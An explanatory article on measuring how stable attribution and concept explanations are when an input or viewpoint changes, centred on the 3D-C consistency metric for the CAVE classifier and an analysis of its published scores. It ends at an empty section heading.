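# Measuring whether attribution and concept explanations stay stable when the input or viewpoint changes, with 3D-C as the central case

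## What it means for an explanation to be stable

Machine-learning models such as image classifiers and credit-scoring systems compute their outputs with more arithmetic than anyone can follow. Explanation methods try to summarise that arithmetic, usually by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to the output. An explanation is stable if it changes little when the input changes in a way that should not matter, such as some noise in a photograph, a different camera angle or an income recorded a few dollars too low. To measure stability, a researcher changes the input, runs the explanation method again and compares the two explanations. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding how to compare them and how to interpret a good score.

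### Attribution maps and concept attributions

An image classifier might give a photograph a score of 0.9 for "motorbike". An attribution map for that score assigns a number to each pixel, so a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gets 50,176 numbers. People usually view the map as a heat map laid over the photograph, which might be bright over the wheels and fuel tank and dark over the road.

A concept attribution map shows where in an image a model detects one concept. A concept is an internal unit, direction or cluster of features in the model that people treat as one meaningful thing, such as "front wheel". *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (Pham, Jesslen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAVE, a classifier built around such concepts. CAVE compares the features at each location in the image with a short list of concept vectors and adds up the best matches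 to get the score for a class. Pham and colleagues then trace that score back from the concepts to the pixels, using a rule that keeps the total unchanged. A clustering algorithm found the concepts, so a name like "front wheel" is a person's interpretation of what a cluster picks out.

Attribution works the same way on a table of data, where the features are columns instead of pixels. The invented attributions below are for a loan application that a model rejected and for a copy with slightly different figures, which it also rejected.

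| Feature | Attribution, original | Attribution, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Debt | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Income | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Years in job | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Age | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for producing such numbers. Eight of them recur in work on stability, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe them all:

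- Gradients: the slope of the output with respect to each feature, that is, how fast the output would move if the feature moved a tiny bit.
- SmoothGrad: the average of the gradients over many noisy copies of the input.
- Integrated Gradients: the gradients added up along a straight line from a baseline input, often a black image, to the real one, and scaled by how far each feature lies from the baseline.
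- Grad-CAM: a coarse heat map from a late layer of an image network, with each channel of the layer weighted by the gradient of the class score.
- Guided backpropagation: gradients with the negative signals dropped on the way back through the network.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP): the output score, shared out backwards layer by layer so that the total stays constant.
- LIME: the coefficients of a simple linear model fitted to the real model's answers on many altered copies of the input.
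- SHAP: a feature's average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the features, an idea from game theory that software usually approximates by sampling.

These methods rest on different assumptions, and even one method can give different results under different settings. Sarpong and Commey use the example of the model f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly, (½, ½); with a baseline of (1, 0), it gives (0, 1). Both results are correct, because each explains the change in f from a different baseline. A stability test therefore has to hold the method and its settings fixed, or it will count differences caused by them as instability.

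### Why people want it

Suppose a lender's model takes two inputs, debt and missed payments, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and sets an applicant's risk equal to the larger one. Ana has debt of 0.50 and missed payments of 0.49, while Ben has 0.49 and 0.50, so both get a risk of 0.50. The gradient attributes Ana's risk entirely to debt, (1, 0), and Ben's entirely to missed payments, (0, 1). A loan officer who sees both explanations has two conflicting accounts of practically the same case and no reason to prefer one.

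People who get conflicting explanations often have no sound way to choose between them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as sticking to a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The study covered conflicts between methods on one input, but users face the same difficulty when explanations conflict across neighbouring inputs.

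Ana's gradient and Ben's gradient differ, but both are exactly right. A tiny increase in Ana's debt raises her risk, while a tiny increase in her missed payments leaves it unchanged. So the argument by Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, that differing explanations for similar points cannot credibly all be correct, seems a little too strong. Each gradient is correct, but only for very small changes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, make a narrower argument for stability based on this limit. If an explanation is to be valid around a point, it should stay roughly constant there, and only then can anyone use it in place of the model to predict what happens nearby.

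Stability is also practical to test, because the test needs only two explanations and a way to compare them, not a ground-truth attribution, which nobody has.

### The four choices behind every score

Every stability test fixes a perturbation, a correspondence, a distance and a way of aggregating.

The perturbation is a change to the input that should not matter, and choosing one takes judgment. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of software that detects attacks on networked devices, takes 100 records of network traffic, half benign and half attacks, and adds noise to only nine continuous statistics, such as the packet rate. The noise scale for each is 1% of its interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of its values). Of ten altered copies per record, the study keeps at most five, and only those for which the model gives the same class with similar confidence. This filter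 makes the score easier to interpret, but it also limits the test to changes that barely affect the model's prediction. Noise makes no sense for categories such as the type of a criminal charge, so for such data Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare real cases that lie close together.

Correspondence is the rule for matching locations in one explanation to locations in the other. The matching is trivial for the loan table, where income is compared with income, and for an image with faint noise, where each pixel is compared with itself. But when the camera moves, the front wheel lands on different pixels, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison would penalize an explanation that still highlights the wheel. Pham and colleagues address this problem with 3D Consistency (3D-C), which compares concept attributions on the surface of a shared 3D model.

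The next step is to measure how much the two explanations differ. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences across features. For the loan table that is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.40, where 0 would mean no change. Rank correlation compares only the order of the features. The ranks down the table are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in the original explanation and 2, 1, 5, 3, 4 in the altered one, so the squared differences in rank sum to 8. Spearman's formula then gives 1 − (6 × 8)/(5 × 24) = 0.6, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order). Top-k overlap is the share of the k largest features that the two explanations have in common. Here it is 1 for the top two features, which are the same pair, and 0.67 for the top three, since two of the three match.

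So the same pair of explanations is perfectly stable or noticeably unstable depending on whether k is two or three. Cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, is 0.94 for this pair. Each measure also misses something. Doubling every number in the original column leaves the order and the top features unchanged, but the L1 distance is 1.0. If the 0.40 for missed payments becomes −0.40, missed payments now count in the applicant's favour, but top-k overlap stays the same because it normally ranks features by magnitude. Users would care about the flipped sign, which 19 of the 25 data scientists interviewed by Krishna and colleagues counted as a disagreement. In the same interviews, 24 thought that raw values from different methods were not comparable. That objection is weaker when a single method produced both explanations, which is why L1 remains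 common in stability tests. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) makes a similar distinction, using the closely related L2 distance for absolute drift and cosine distance for changes in relative importance.

Aggregation turns many comparisons into one score. If 99 perturbations each move an explanation by 0.01 and one moves it by 2, the average is about 0.03 and the maximum is 2. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) describes both conventions, a weighted sum of differences between pairs of inputs and a maximum over neighbours. An average describes how much accidental noise will usually change an explanation, while a maximum describes how much somebody could change it on purpose. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the same radius of 0.1 to test random perturbations and to search step by step for the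 perturbation that changes the attribution map most while leaving the prediction unchanged.

### Faithfulness, model robustness and rerun variation

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes. The gradients for Ana and Ben are faithful but unstable. An explanation can also be stable without being faithful, as guided backpropagation shows. Sarpong and Commey report an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of image classifiers with random values, which destroyed what the classifiers had learned. The guided-backpropagation maps still looked much as before. A map that depends on the picture and hardly at all on the model can stay very stable when the picture changes slightly.

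The model's own robustness, meaning how little its output changes, is a separate matter. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for a small perturbation of a photograph of a bullmastiff that would change the gradient map as much as possible. The map changed drastically, while the classifier's probability for the breed only went from 0.7308 to 0.7307. The instability there comes from the explanation, or at least not from the prediction. When the model itself is fragile, it is much less clear what the explanation should do. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine a classifier that relies partly on background noise, and on different noise in each image. Someone debugging the classifier wants the explanation to include the noise, even if that makes it unstable, while someone trying to learn about the subject of the photographs wants the noise left out. One response, in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based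 Explanations* (2022), is to measure the change in the explanation relative to the change in the model's behaviour.

Rerun variation is the change in an explanation when the same method runs again on the same input. LIME and SHAP usually draw random samples, which causes some rerun variation. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each of several methods 50 times on each of 50 cases per dataset. On two of their four datasets, SHAP gave practically identical numbers every time because its sample was large. This result doesn't show how much SHAP's explanation would change for a neighbouring input. The plain gradient has no random part and therefore no rerun variation, yet Ana's and Ben's gradients are still an L1 distance of 2 apart.

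Dai and colleagues define instability as the average L1 distance between an explanation and the explanations of noisy copies of the input, and inconsistency as the same average over reruns on the same input with new random seeds. Confusing the two can make a measurement misleading. If a method scores 0.40 on instability and 0.35 on inconsistency, the input noise accounts for very little of the instability. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found LIME especially unstable but don't report how much its explanations vary between reruns, so some of that instability may come from LIME's random sampling.

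Dai and colleagues also tested whether a faithfulness measure, instability and inconsistency differed between demographic groups, across 36 combinations of dataset, model and method. They found significant gaps in 11 combinations for faithfulness, 5 for instability and 1 for inconsistency. These different counts are only weak evidence that the three measures are not interchangeable, because a noisier measure reaches significance less often.

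### Better, or only less informative

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, would bring Ana's and Ben's explanations closer together. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, Ana's becomes roughly (0.53, 0.47) and Ben's (0.47, 0.53), so the distance between them falls from 2 to about 0.1. The new explanations are arguably better, because both warning signs matter about equally for people in their position.

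If the noise is made extremely wide, with a standard deviation of 10, the distance between Ana's and Ben's explanations falls further, to about 0.001. But the wide noise also distorts the explanation for Carla, who has debt of 0.9 and missed payments of 0.1. Her risk comes from debt alone, because her missed payments would have to pass 0.9 before they made any difference. The narrow noise correctly leaves her explanation at (1, 0), while the wide noise changes it to (0.52, 0.48). The stability score is now at its highest because every applicant gets nearly the same explanation.

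The central difficulty with measuring stability is that a score can improve because the explanation got better or because it now contains less, and the score alone does not distinguish the two. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out the extreme case, an explanation that is the same for every input.

Making an explanation more stable does not always make it less faithful. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proves that smoothing can, under certain conditions, make an explanation both less sensitive to the input and more faithful, and its experiments support this. In *Is your explanation stable?* (2022), the proposed smoothing method slightly lowers the faithfulness of some explanations on traditional measures but raises it significantly on measures designed to be robust to noise. The paper suggests this may be because unsmoothed explanations fit artefacts,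 which inflates their scores on clean inputs. However, the robust measures come from the same paper as the method, so they are not fully independent support.

Sarpong and Commey argue that the real conflict is between faithfulness at a single point and faithfulness averaged over a neighbourhood. On that view, Ana's smoothed explanation describes her neighbourhood well but her exact position poorly. Whether the smoothing was worthwhile depends on how large a neighbourhood the user cares about, which no stability score measures. Interpreting a stability score also requires a null baseline, which is the score that an explanation with no information about the model would get on the same test. If the null baseline is 0.95, a score of 0.93 is not a good result.

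## How 3D-C compares concepts on the surface of a 3D model

3D-C uses an object's shape to determine which areas correspond in photographs taken from different angles. Pixel positions cannot establish this correspondence, so researchers have often relied on people to outline the parts of each object by hand.

### Why not use labelled parts?

Some scores for prototype networks (classifiers that compare patches of an image with examples learned in training) work roughly by checking whether a concept always falls on the same part, such as a motorbike's saddle or front wheel, as labelled by human annotators. Pham and colleagues object that a classifier is trained only to get the class right, not to divide up a motorbike the way the annotators did. It might learn a concept that covers the fork and the top half of the front wheel in every photograph. This concept is consistent, but it could score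 badly because it doesn't match any one labelled part.

Part labels are also scarce. Pham and colleagues separately measure how well concepts fit labelled parts, using Pascal-Part, a dataset with hand-outlined parts. Even there, boats have only a whole-object outline because they have no consistent set of parts. The researchers can compute 3D-C on four datasets, including ImageNet3D, which has 189 classes with good enough annotations.

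3D-C assumes that a meaningful concept should fall on the same region of the object whatever the pose or weather. That seems right for "front wheel", but it is less obvious for chrome or red paint, which a person would recognise at once and which can be almost anywhere on a motorbike. 3D-C therefore measures whether a concept has a fixed place on the object, which is a narrower question than whether it has a fixed meaning.

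### How CAVE finds its concepts

Pham and colleagues introduced 3D-C together with their classifier, CAVE, but the two use different 3D shapes. CAVE has a plain ellipsoid for each class, while 3D-C has a detailed mesh. Because 3D-C does not use the ellipsoids, Pham and colleagues can also compute the score for nine other concept methods, several of which contain no 3D shape.

CAVE builds on *NOVUM* (Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier classifier that gives each class a box with about 1,100 points spread over its surface. Each point has a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes what that part of the object looks like. Training requires the object's pose in every photograph. The program uses the pose to project each visible point into the photograph and picks the image feature closest to where it lands. It then adjusts the network so that this feature resembles the point's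 vector and differs from the vectors of other classes, of the background and of distant points on the same object. The point's vector is a running average of the features matched to it, so on the motorbike box, a point low on the front summarises what that spot looks like on many motorbikes. Training does not push the vectors of neighbouring points apart, so they can end up similar.

Pham and colleagues replace the box with an ellipsoid and discard any point visible in fewer than 10% of the training images. They then run K-means, an algorithm that sorts vectors into a chosen number of groups, with 20 groups per class. The average of each group is a concept. Because neighbouring points tend to have similar vectors, a concept usually corresponds to a patch of the surface, such as the area around the front wheel.

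To classify a photograph of 640 by 800 pixels, CAVE computes a grid of 80 by 100 image features. At each location it finds the concept of the class with the highest cosine similarity to the feature there, and it adds up these best similarities over the whole grid:

s = Σ over locations i of max over concepts j of (fᵢ · hⱼ)

Here, s is the class score, fᵢ is the image feature at location i, and hⱼ is the vector for concept j, with all vectors scaled to length 1. If the feature at a location has a similarity of 0.9 with the front-wheel concept and 0.4 with the saddle concept, that location adds 0.9 to the motorbike score, and this contribution is attributed to the front-wheel concept.

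The formula does not include a location's position. Jesslen and colleagues deliberately left geometry out of this step, which makes it very fast. As a result, CAVE could match its front-wheel concept to a patch of sky if their features were similar. The 3D shape guides training but does not guarantee that a concept will appear in the right place on a new photograph, so its consistency is worth testing.

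The last step is to trace each concept back to the pixels, which CAVE does with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Pham and colleagues found that the standard version loses or misplaces some of the score in this kind of network, and they added rules for two operations:

- Where the network joins two feature maps together, each map gets back the relevance that belongs to its own channels, and the padding gets none.
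- Where the network matches a feature to a concept, the channels of the feature share the relevance in proportion to what each contributed to the similarity. For the feature (0.6, 0.8) and the concept (0.8, 0.6), each channel contributed 0.48, so each gets half.

Each concept's map uses only the relevance from the locations where that concept was the best match. Other attribution methods could also produce these maps, and Pham and colleagues get different 3D-C scores for CAVE when they substitute Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients. A 3D-C score therefore depends on both the concept and the method used to trace it to the pixels.

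### From attribution maps to a score

The calculation takes one concept at a time. It needs an attribution map for every test image in which the concept is present, the pose of the object in each image, and one mesh for the class. The mesh comes from a computer-aided design (CAD) file and represents the surface of a typical object in the class, such as a motorbike, as many small triangles.

Pham and colleagues first set every negative attribution to zero, which leaves only the pixels that counted in favour of the concept. They then divide the remaining values by their total, so each map sums to 1. A faint detection therefore counts as much as a strong one, because only the distribution over the image matters. For example, a concept that supplied 40% of the class score in one photograph and 2% in another can still be perfectly consistent.

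Next they turn the mesh to face the same way as the object in the photograph. They use the true pose if the dataset provides it. Otherwise they estimate it with *Orient Anything* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a model that predicts three angles from a single image: how far round the object the camera is, how high it is and how far it is tilted. Wang and colleagues trained the model on two million rendered images of 3D objects whose fronts they had identified automatically. For each angle, the model assigns a probability to every one-degree step, and the estimate is the most probable step. The model also predicts whether the object has a meaningful front, since a ball or a round stool has none. Pham and colleagues report that *Orient Anything*'s mistakes often involve symmetric objects such as tables and boats.

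Once the mesh is in position, each pixel on the object lies over one visible triangle, and the pixel's attribution is added to that triangle's total. If three pixels with attributions of 0.05 each fall on the same triangle, its total is 0.15. Triangles on the far side of the object get no attribution, and any attribution on the background is discarded because no triangle lies under it.

This projection turns each image into a list of totals, one for each triangle. The lists are comparable in a way that the original pixels were not, because a given triangle is at the same place on the mesh for every photograph. The score compares them in pairs:

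3D-C = 1 − ½ · (1/n²) · Σ over x ≠ x′ of ‖Ω(x) − Ω(x′)‖₁

- x and x′ are two different test images of the class.
- Ω(x) is the list of triangle totals for the concept in image x.
- ‖Ω(x) − Ω(x′)‖₁ is the L1 distance between the two lists.
- n is the number of test images in which the concept is present.
- Σ adds up the distances for all ordered pairs, so it counts each pair of images twice.

If two lists each sum to 1 and have no triangle in common, the L1 distance between them is 2. Halving the distance puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracting the result from 1 makes a higher score mean more consistency. Half the L1 distance is the share of the attribution that would have to move to a different triangle to make the two lists identical.

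### A worked example

Imagine a bicycle mesh with only four triangles and three photographs, A, B and C, in which CAVE has detected its front-wheel concept. After the projection, the totals are:

| Photograph | Front rim | Front hub | Rear wheel | Saddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

The distance between A and B is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The distance between A and C is 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.6, and between B and C it is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.6. The three distances add up to 3.6, or 7.2 when each pair counts twice. Dividing by n² = 9 gives 0.8. Half of that is 0.4, so the score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

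A plain average over the three pairs would have been 1.2, giving a score of 0.4. The formula gives a higher score because n² also counts each photograph's comparison with itself, where the distance is always 0. These self-comparisons make up a third of the total with three photographs, but with 200 they can raise the score by at most 0.005.

In the example, A and B share 80% of their attribution, and C shares 20% with each of them, so no single pair scores 0.6. The score is an average, and only the separate distances show this spread.

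Photograph C is modelled on a real failure. Pham and colleagues found that CAVE's front-wheel concept for bicycles sometimes also responds to the back wheel when the perspective is extreme or the bicycle is badly deformed. The score doesn't account for how understandable this mistake is. Every distance would be the same if the 0.8 in photograph C were on the saddle instead.

### Rare concepts and heat maps

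A concept that appears in a single test image has no pairs to compare, so its sum is zero and its score is a perfect 1. A concept that appears in only a few images can also look consistent by chance. Pham and colleagues therefore exclude any concept that appears in fewer than 50% of its class's test images.

The rule also removes some concepts that might be good. If one motorbike in ten has a sidecar, a sidecar concept would get no score, however reliably the model detected it. Because the threshold is a share of the images, a concept in a class with ten test images needs to appear in only five to get a score, which is still very few. The definition doesn't specify how much attribution a concept needs to count as present.

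Each concept that passes the threshold gets its own score. Pham and colleagues report one number for each class and take the unweighted average of these to score a dataset.

They also show their concepts as heat maps on the mesh. To make one, they add up each triangle's totals over all the test images of the class and rescale the results to run from 0 to 1. The project page for an earlier version of the work, *Escaping Plato's Cave* (Pham, Schiele and colleagues, 2025), has six of these heat maps for bicycles, each based on 100 test images.

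A heat map can't replace the score, because adding up the images hides how they differ. The totals for photographs A, B and C add up to (1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0). If the concept had instead been spread over the front rim, front hub and rear wheel in the same proportions in every photograph, roughly (0.40, 0.33, 0.27, 0), the sum and the heat map would be the same, but 3D-C would be 1 instead of 0.6. A heat map with one small bright patch is better evidence of consistency, because it can only occur if the attribution falls there in most of the images.

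### Everything varies at once

The loan example and the noisy photographs each compare an input with an altered copy of it. 3D-C instead uses test images of different objects of the same class, such as a red scooter in a car park and a racing motorbike on a track. The viewpoint, object shape, background, lighting and anything blocking the view all vary at once.

This is closer to how people use a classifier than adding faint noise to a photograph, but it makes the cause of a low score hard to identify. The same score could result from a concept that fails when the camera moves or from one that works well from new viewpoints but fails on unusual shapes. Some of the variation should also change the attribution. A photograph taken from behind may not show the front wheel, so a sensible explanation would attribute nothing to it.

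Pham and colleagues partly separate the causes through their choice of datasets. OccludedP3D+ contains pictures that are partly covered, at one of three levels ranging from 20–40% to 60–80%. OOD-CV contains photographs with unusual context, pose, shape, texture or weather, and labels each photograph accordingly. If the score is lower on foggy photographs than on ordinary ones, fog is a plausible cause, but the foggy photographs also show different objects from different angles and may differ in other ways.

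Isolating the effect of viewpoint would take many images of one object from different angles. Wang and colleagues rendered such images to train their pose model, with 40 random views of each 3D object. The object's shape would stay fixed across these views, so any change in the attributions on the mesh would come from the viewpoint. However, a classifier trained on photographs may respond differently to computer renderings.

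### Scope and limits

Pham and colleagues acknowledge that 3D-C needs a mesh for every class, which limits it to datasets with reliable CAD models, such as Pascal3D+ and ImageNet3D. They expect this restriction to ease as collections of 3D objects grow and software gets better at generating meshes from text or images. This seems plausible for chairs and cars, but landscapes, diseased tissue and many other things that people classify have no typical shape to model.

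Each class also has only one mesh, although its members differ in shape. If a motorbike's frame is much longer than the mesh's, attribution correctly placed on the bike's front wheel might land beside the mesh's front wheel. Pham and colleagues accept that a single mesh does not capture all this variation but argue that it still gives a stable reference for comparing concepts. They also note that adding up attribution over whole triangles can smooth away very fine detail. Both compromises make the metric practical on large datasets, and they probably do less harm when concepts cover large regions, as CAVE's tend to.

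3D-C suits rigid objects best. CAVE assumes a fixed shape for each class, which Pham and colleagues say works for rigid and moderately varying classes but does not directly capture highly flexible ones such as humans. 3D-C has the same limitation as long as it relies on one rigid mesh. A person's hand can be beside the hip in one photograph and above the head in the next, so the mesh would need to bend for a hand concept to map to the right place.

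Their experiments also focus on photographs with one main object. When a photograph shows several objects of the same class, CAVE sometimes finds a concept on more than one of them and sometimes only on the central one. It was not trained for such scenes. A single mesh in one pose can match only one of the objects.

The boats in ImageNet3D are harder to judge. Pham and colleagues describe a concept that appears only on the stern in some photographs and on both the bow and the stern in others. They explain this partly by the variety of boats and partly by symmetry, and suggest that when the two ends look alike, the concept covers the ends of the hull in general. If they are right, the concept may mean much the same thing in all of these photographs, but 3D-C still counts the change in location as inconsistency.

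## What the published 3D-C scores show

Pham and colleagues computed 3D-C for CAVE and nine other methods on four datasets, and CAVE had the highest average on all four. Its lead is large on ordinary photographs and small when something covers part of the object. The size of the lead also depends a good deal on how the researchers traced CAVE's concepts back to the pixels.

### The comparison

The models were trained on two of the datasets. Pascal3D+ has about 30,000 photographs of 12 kinds of object, from aeroplanes to TV monitors, and ImageNet3D has more than 86,000 photographs of a much wider range of objects. The other two are for testing only. OccludedP3D+ has roughly 10,000 Pascal3D+ pictures with partly covered objects at each of three levels of occlusion, and OOD-CV includes 2,632 unusual photographs from the internet.

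Four of the nine other methods extract concepts from an already trained classifier. CRAFT and ICE break its activations down into a few recurring patterns, MCD clusters the activations, and PCX finds patterns in relevance maps. Pham and colleagues applied all four to a version of NOVUM trained with true object poses. NOVUM is the classifier that CAVE builds on. The other five methods are classifiers with built-in concepts. ProtoPNet, TesNet, PIP-Net and MGProto are prototype networks, and LF-CBM scores each image against a list of concepts generated by GPT-3.

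Every method uses a ResNet-50 image network, and most use 20 concepts per class. The exceptions are LF-CBM, which determines the number automatically, and MCD, which uses a target for how much of the prediction its concepts should account for. CAVE was trained with estimated poses, and its scores are averages over ten random seeds. The other methods each have a single score, with no indication of how much it would vary.

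| Method | Source of concepts | Pascal3D+ | ImageNet3D | OccludedP3D+ | OOD-CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAVE | Built in | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| CRAFT | Found in NOVUM | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| ICE | Found in NOVUM | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| MCD | Found in NOVUM | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| PCX | Found in NOVUM | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| TesNet | Built in | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
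| ProtoPNet | Built in | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| MGProto | Built in | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| LF-CBM | Built in | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| PIP-Net | Built in | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

In a 2026 workshop version of the paper, Pham and colleagues conclude that CAVE's concepts "remain more stable under viewpoint and nuisance shifts", where a nuisance is something like fog or an unusual background. The OOD-CV scores support this comparative claim well, because CAVE is 0.09 ahead of the next best methods and its standard deviation across seeds is 0.002.

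The evidence from occluded pictures is weaker, with CAVE scoring 0.23 and ProtoPNet 0.21. CAVE's standard deviation is 0.006, so its small lead may well be real. Pham and colleagues write that all methods become less consistent on the two harder datasets, but ProtoPNet's score rises from 0.19 on Pascal3D+ to 0.21 under occlusion. CAVE loses more than two-fifths of its score but stays ahead because it started so much higher.

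Even 0.40 is modest in absolute terms, since it means that for two photographs of the same class, on average at most about 40% of a concept's attribution falls on the same triangles of the mesh. These scores therefore support the claim that CAVE's concepts are more consistent than other methods' better than they support the abstract's description of them as "consistent and meaningful".

The four methods applied to NOVUM all explain the same network, but their scores on Pascal3D+ range from 0.10 to 0.28, which shows how much the score depends on the way concepts are extracted. CRAFT and ICE beat every prototype network on that dataset, and Pham and colleagues suggest this may be because NOVUM had learned from 3D poses. Under occlusion, three of the four prototype networks beat CRAFT and ICE. PIP-Net's 0.00 on OOD-CV probably means that none of its concepts appeared in enough images to be scored.

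### Changes that make little difference

Pham and colleagues also tested CAVE with 5, 10, 20 and 40 concepts per class to see how its score changed. The average rose only from 0.38 to 0.41 on Pascal3D+ and fell from 0.42 to 0.40 on ImageNet3D. The largest change was under the heaviest occlusion, from 0.17 with 5 concepts to 0.21 with 40, where the results also varied most between seeds. It is mildly reassuring that the score doesn't drop much with more concepts, because each concept should then cover a smaller patch of the object, making the patches from two photographs less likely to overlap by chance.

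The shape of the 3D volume that CAVE learns from, which is separate from the mesh used for scoring, also matters little. With true poses in training, CAVE scores 0.394 with a sphere, 0.402 with a box, 0.417 with an ellipsoid and 0.426 with a detailed CAD shape. Learning from a CAD shape, the kind 3D-C uses for scoring, therefore adds only 0.009 to the ellipsoid's score. Pham and colleagues kept the ellipsoid because it needs no CAD file and is faster to fit.

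More surprisingly, CAVE loses little when it learns from estimated poses instead of true ones. True poses raise its 3D-C score from 0.40 to 0.42 on Pascal3D+, from 0.40 to 0.43 on ImageNet3D and from 0.24 to 0.26 on OOD-CV, and make no difference under occlusion. The estimates come from *Orient Anything*. For the angle around the object, they are within 30 degrees of the truth for 94% of the training photographs in Pascal3D+ but only 48% in ImageNet3D. Despite these errors, using the estimates on ImageNet3D lowered CAVE's 3D-C score by only 0.03. Its accuracy fell from 88.5% to about 84.6%.

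### The attribution method makes a large difference

The choice of attribution method has the biggest effect in these experiments. Pham and colleagues kept CAVE and its concepts unchanged and traced the concepts to the pixels with six attribution methods. On Pascal3D+, 3D-C was 0.27 with Grad-CAM, 0.29 with standard layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), 0.31 with SmoothGrad, 0.32 with guided backpropagation, 0.35 with Integrated Gradients and 0.40 with their own version of LRP.

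CAVE's score varies by 0.13 depending on the attribution method, slightly more than its lead over CRAFT and ICE. With Grad-CAM, CAVE would have scored just below them, and with standard LRP it would have scored about the same. Under occlusion, the best alternatives to the researchers' own version of LRP reach only 0.19, which would put CAVE behind ProtoPNet.

If a concept scores badly, the model may be detecting different parts of the object in different photographs, or it may be detecting the same part every time while the attribution method also highlights the area around it.

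This complicates the main table, because Pham and colleagues drew the other methods' concepts with the software that came with each method. That is a reasonable way to compare complete packages, since people would use them that way, but it is less suited to comparing the stability of the concepts themselves. To compare that, one could trace the concepts from CRAFT and ICE back through NOVUM with the same modified LRP, since NOVUM and CAVE share an architecture. If their scores rose to 0.35, say, much of CAVE's lead would come from its attribution method.

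One good reason to prefer the modified LRP for CAVE is that it keeps the total relevance almost exactly constant on the way back to the pixels, as Pham and colleagues show, while the standard version does not. But neither a constant total nor a higher 3D-C score guarantees that the relevance lands on the right pixels. For example, guided backpropagation scores higher than standard LRP on 3D-C, even though its maps barely change when someone randomises a network's weights.

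Other measures also rank the attribution methods differently than 3D-C does. Pham and colleagues report a coverage score, whose formula gives the share of positive attribution that falls on the object. Standard LRP puts 73% on the object and Integrated Gradients 57%, yet Integrated Gradients has the higher 3D-C. Apparently, a map can put much of its positive attribution on the background and still be fairly consistent on the mesh.

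The same difficulty arises in other comparisons of concepts. *CFM* (2026) presents a vision model that provides its own map of where each concept appears. Two of the methods it is compared with, DN-CBM and MSAE, don't provide maps, so the researchers used LRP to produce them. CFM did better than both on consistency, but the comparison cannot separate the quality of the concepts from the quality of the LRP maps.

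### Easy and difficult objects

The averages hide very large differences between classes. These are CAVE's scores on Pascal3D+ and on the most heavily covered pictures, along with the average error in *Orient Anything*'s estimate of the angle around the object:

| Class | 3D-C, nothing covered | 3D-C, 60–80% covered | Pose error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV monitor | 0.80 | 0.44 | 10° |
| Bottle | 0.69 | 0.27 | 7° |
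| Sofa | 0.56 | 0.12 | 9° |
| Dining table | 0.46 | 0.19 | 20° |
| Chair | 0.43 | 0.10 | 10° |
| Train | 0.39 | none | 8° |
| Bus | 0.34 | none | 7° |
| Car | 0.30 | 0.07 | 7° |
| Motorbike | 0.25 | 0.08 | 12° |
| Bicycle | 0.24 | 0.08 | 13° |
| Aeroplane | 0.22 | none | 10° |
| Boat | 0.17 | none | 27° |

The gap in 3D-C score between TV monitors and boats is twice the gap between the best and worst methods on the same dataset. TV monitors rank first at every level of occlusion.

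The 3D-C score falls for every class as more of the object is hidden. For sofas it drops from 0.56 to 0.12, and four classes have no consistent concepts at the heaviest occlusion level. The published average for that level, 0.20, apparently excludes those four classes and so understates the decline. The mix of classes also affects the comparison with OOD-CV, which lacks bottles and TV monitors, the two classes where CAVE scores highest.

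Pham and colleagues break down the OOD-CV results by what is unusual about each photograph. They conclude that unusual poses cause the largest drop in both accuracy and 3D-C, followed by weather. The accuracy figures support this, at 73% for unusual poses and 78% for weather, compared with 81% to 83% for the other three categories. The 3D-C scores give it little support because they range only from 0.227 for pose to 0.239 for shape. That difference of 0.012 is smaller than the pose score's standard deviation across seeds, which is 0.018.

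3D-C does not always fall when accuracy does. CAVE recognises only 22% of the buses in unusual poses, yet its 3D-C for those buses is 0.247, slightly higher than for buses in any other category. This suggests that a concept can keep its place on an object that the classifier mostly fails to recognise. The figure for buses rests on few images, however, because unusual poses make up only 8% of the dataset, or about 200 photographs across ten classes.

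### How CAVE's concepts go wrong

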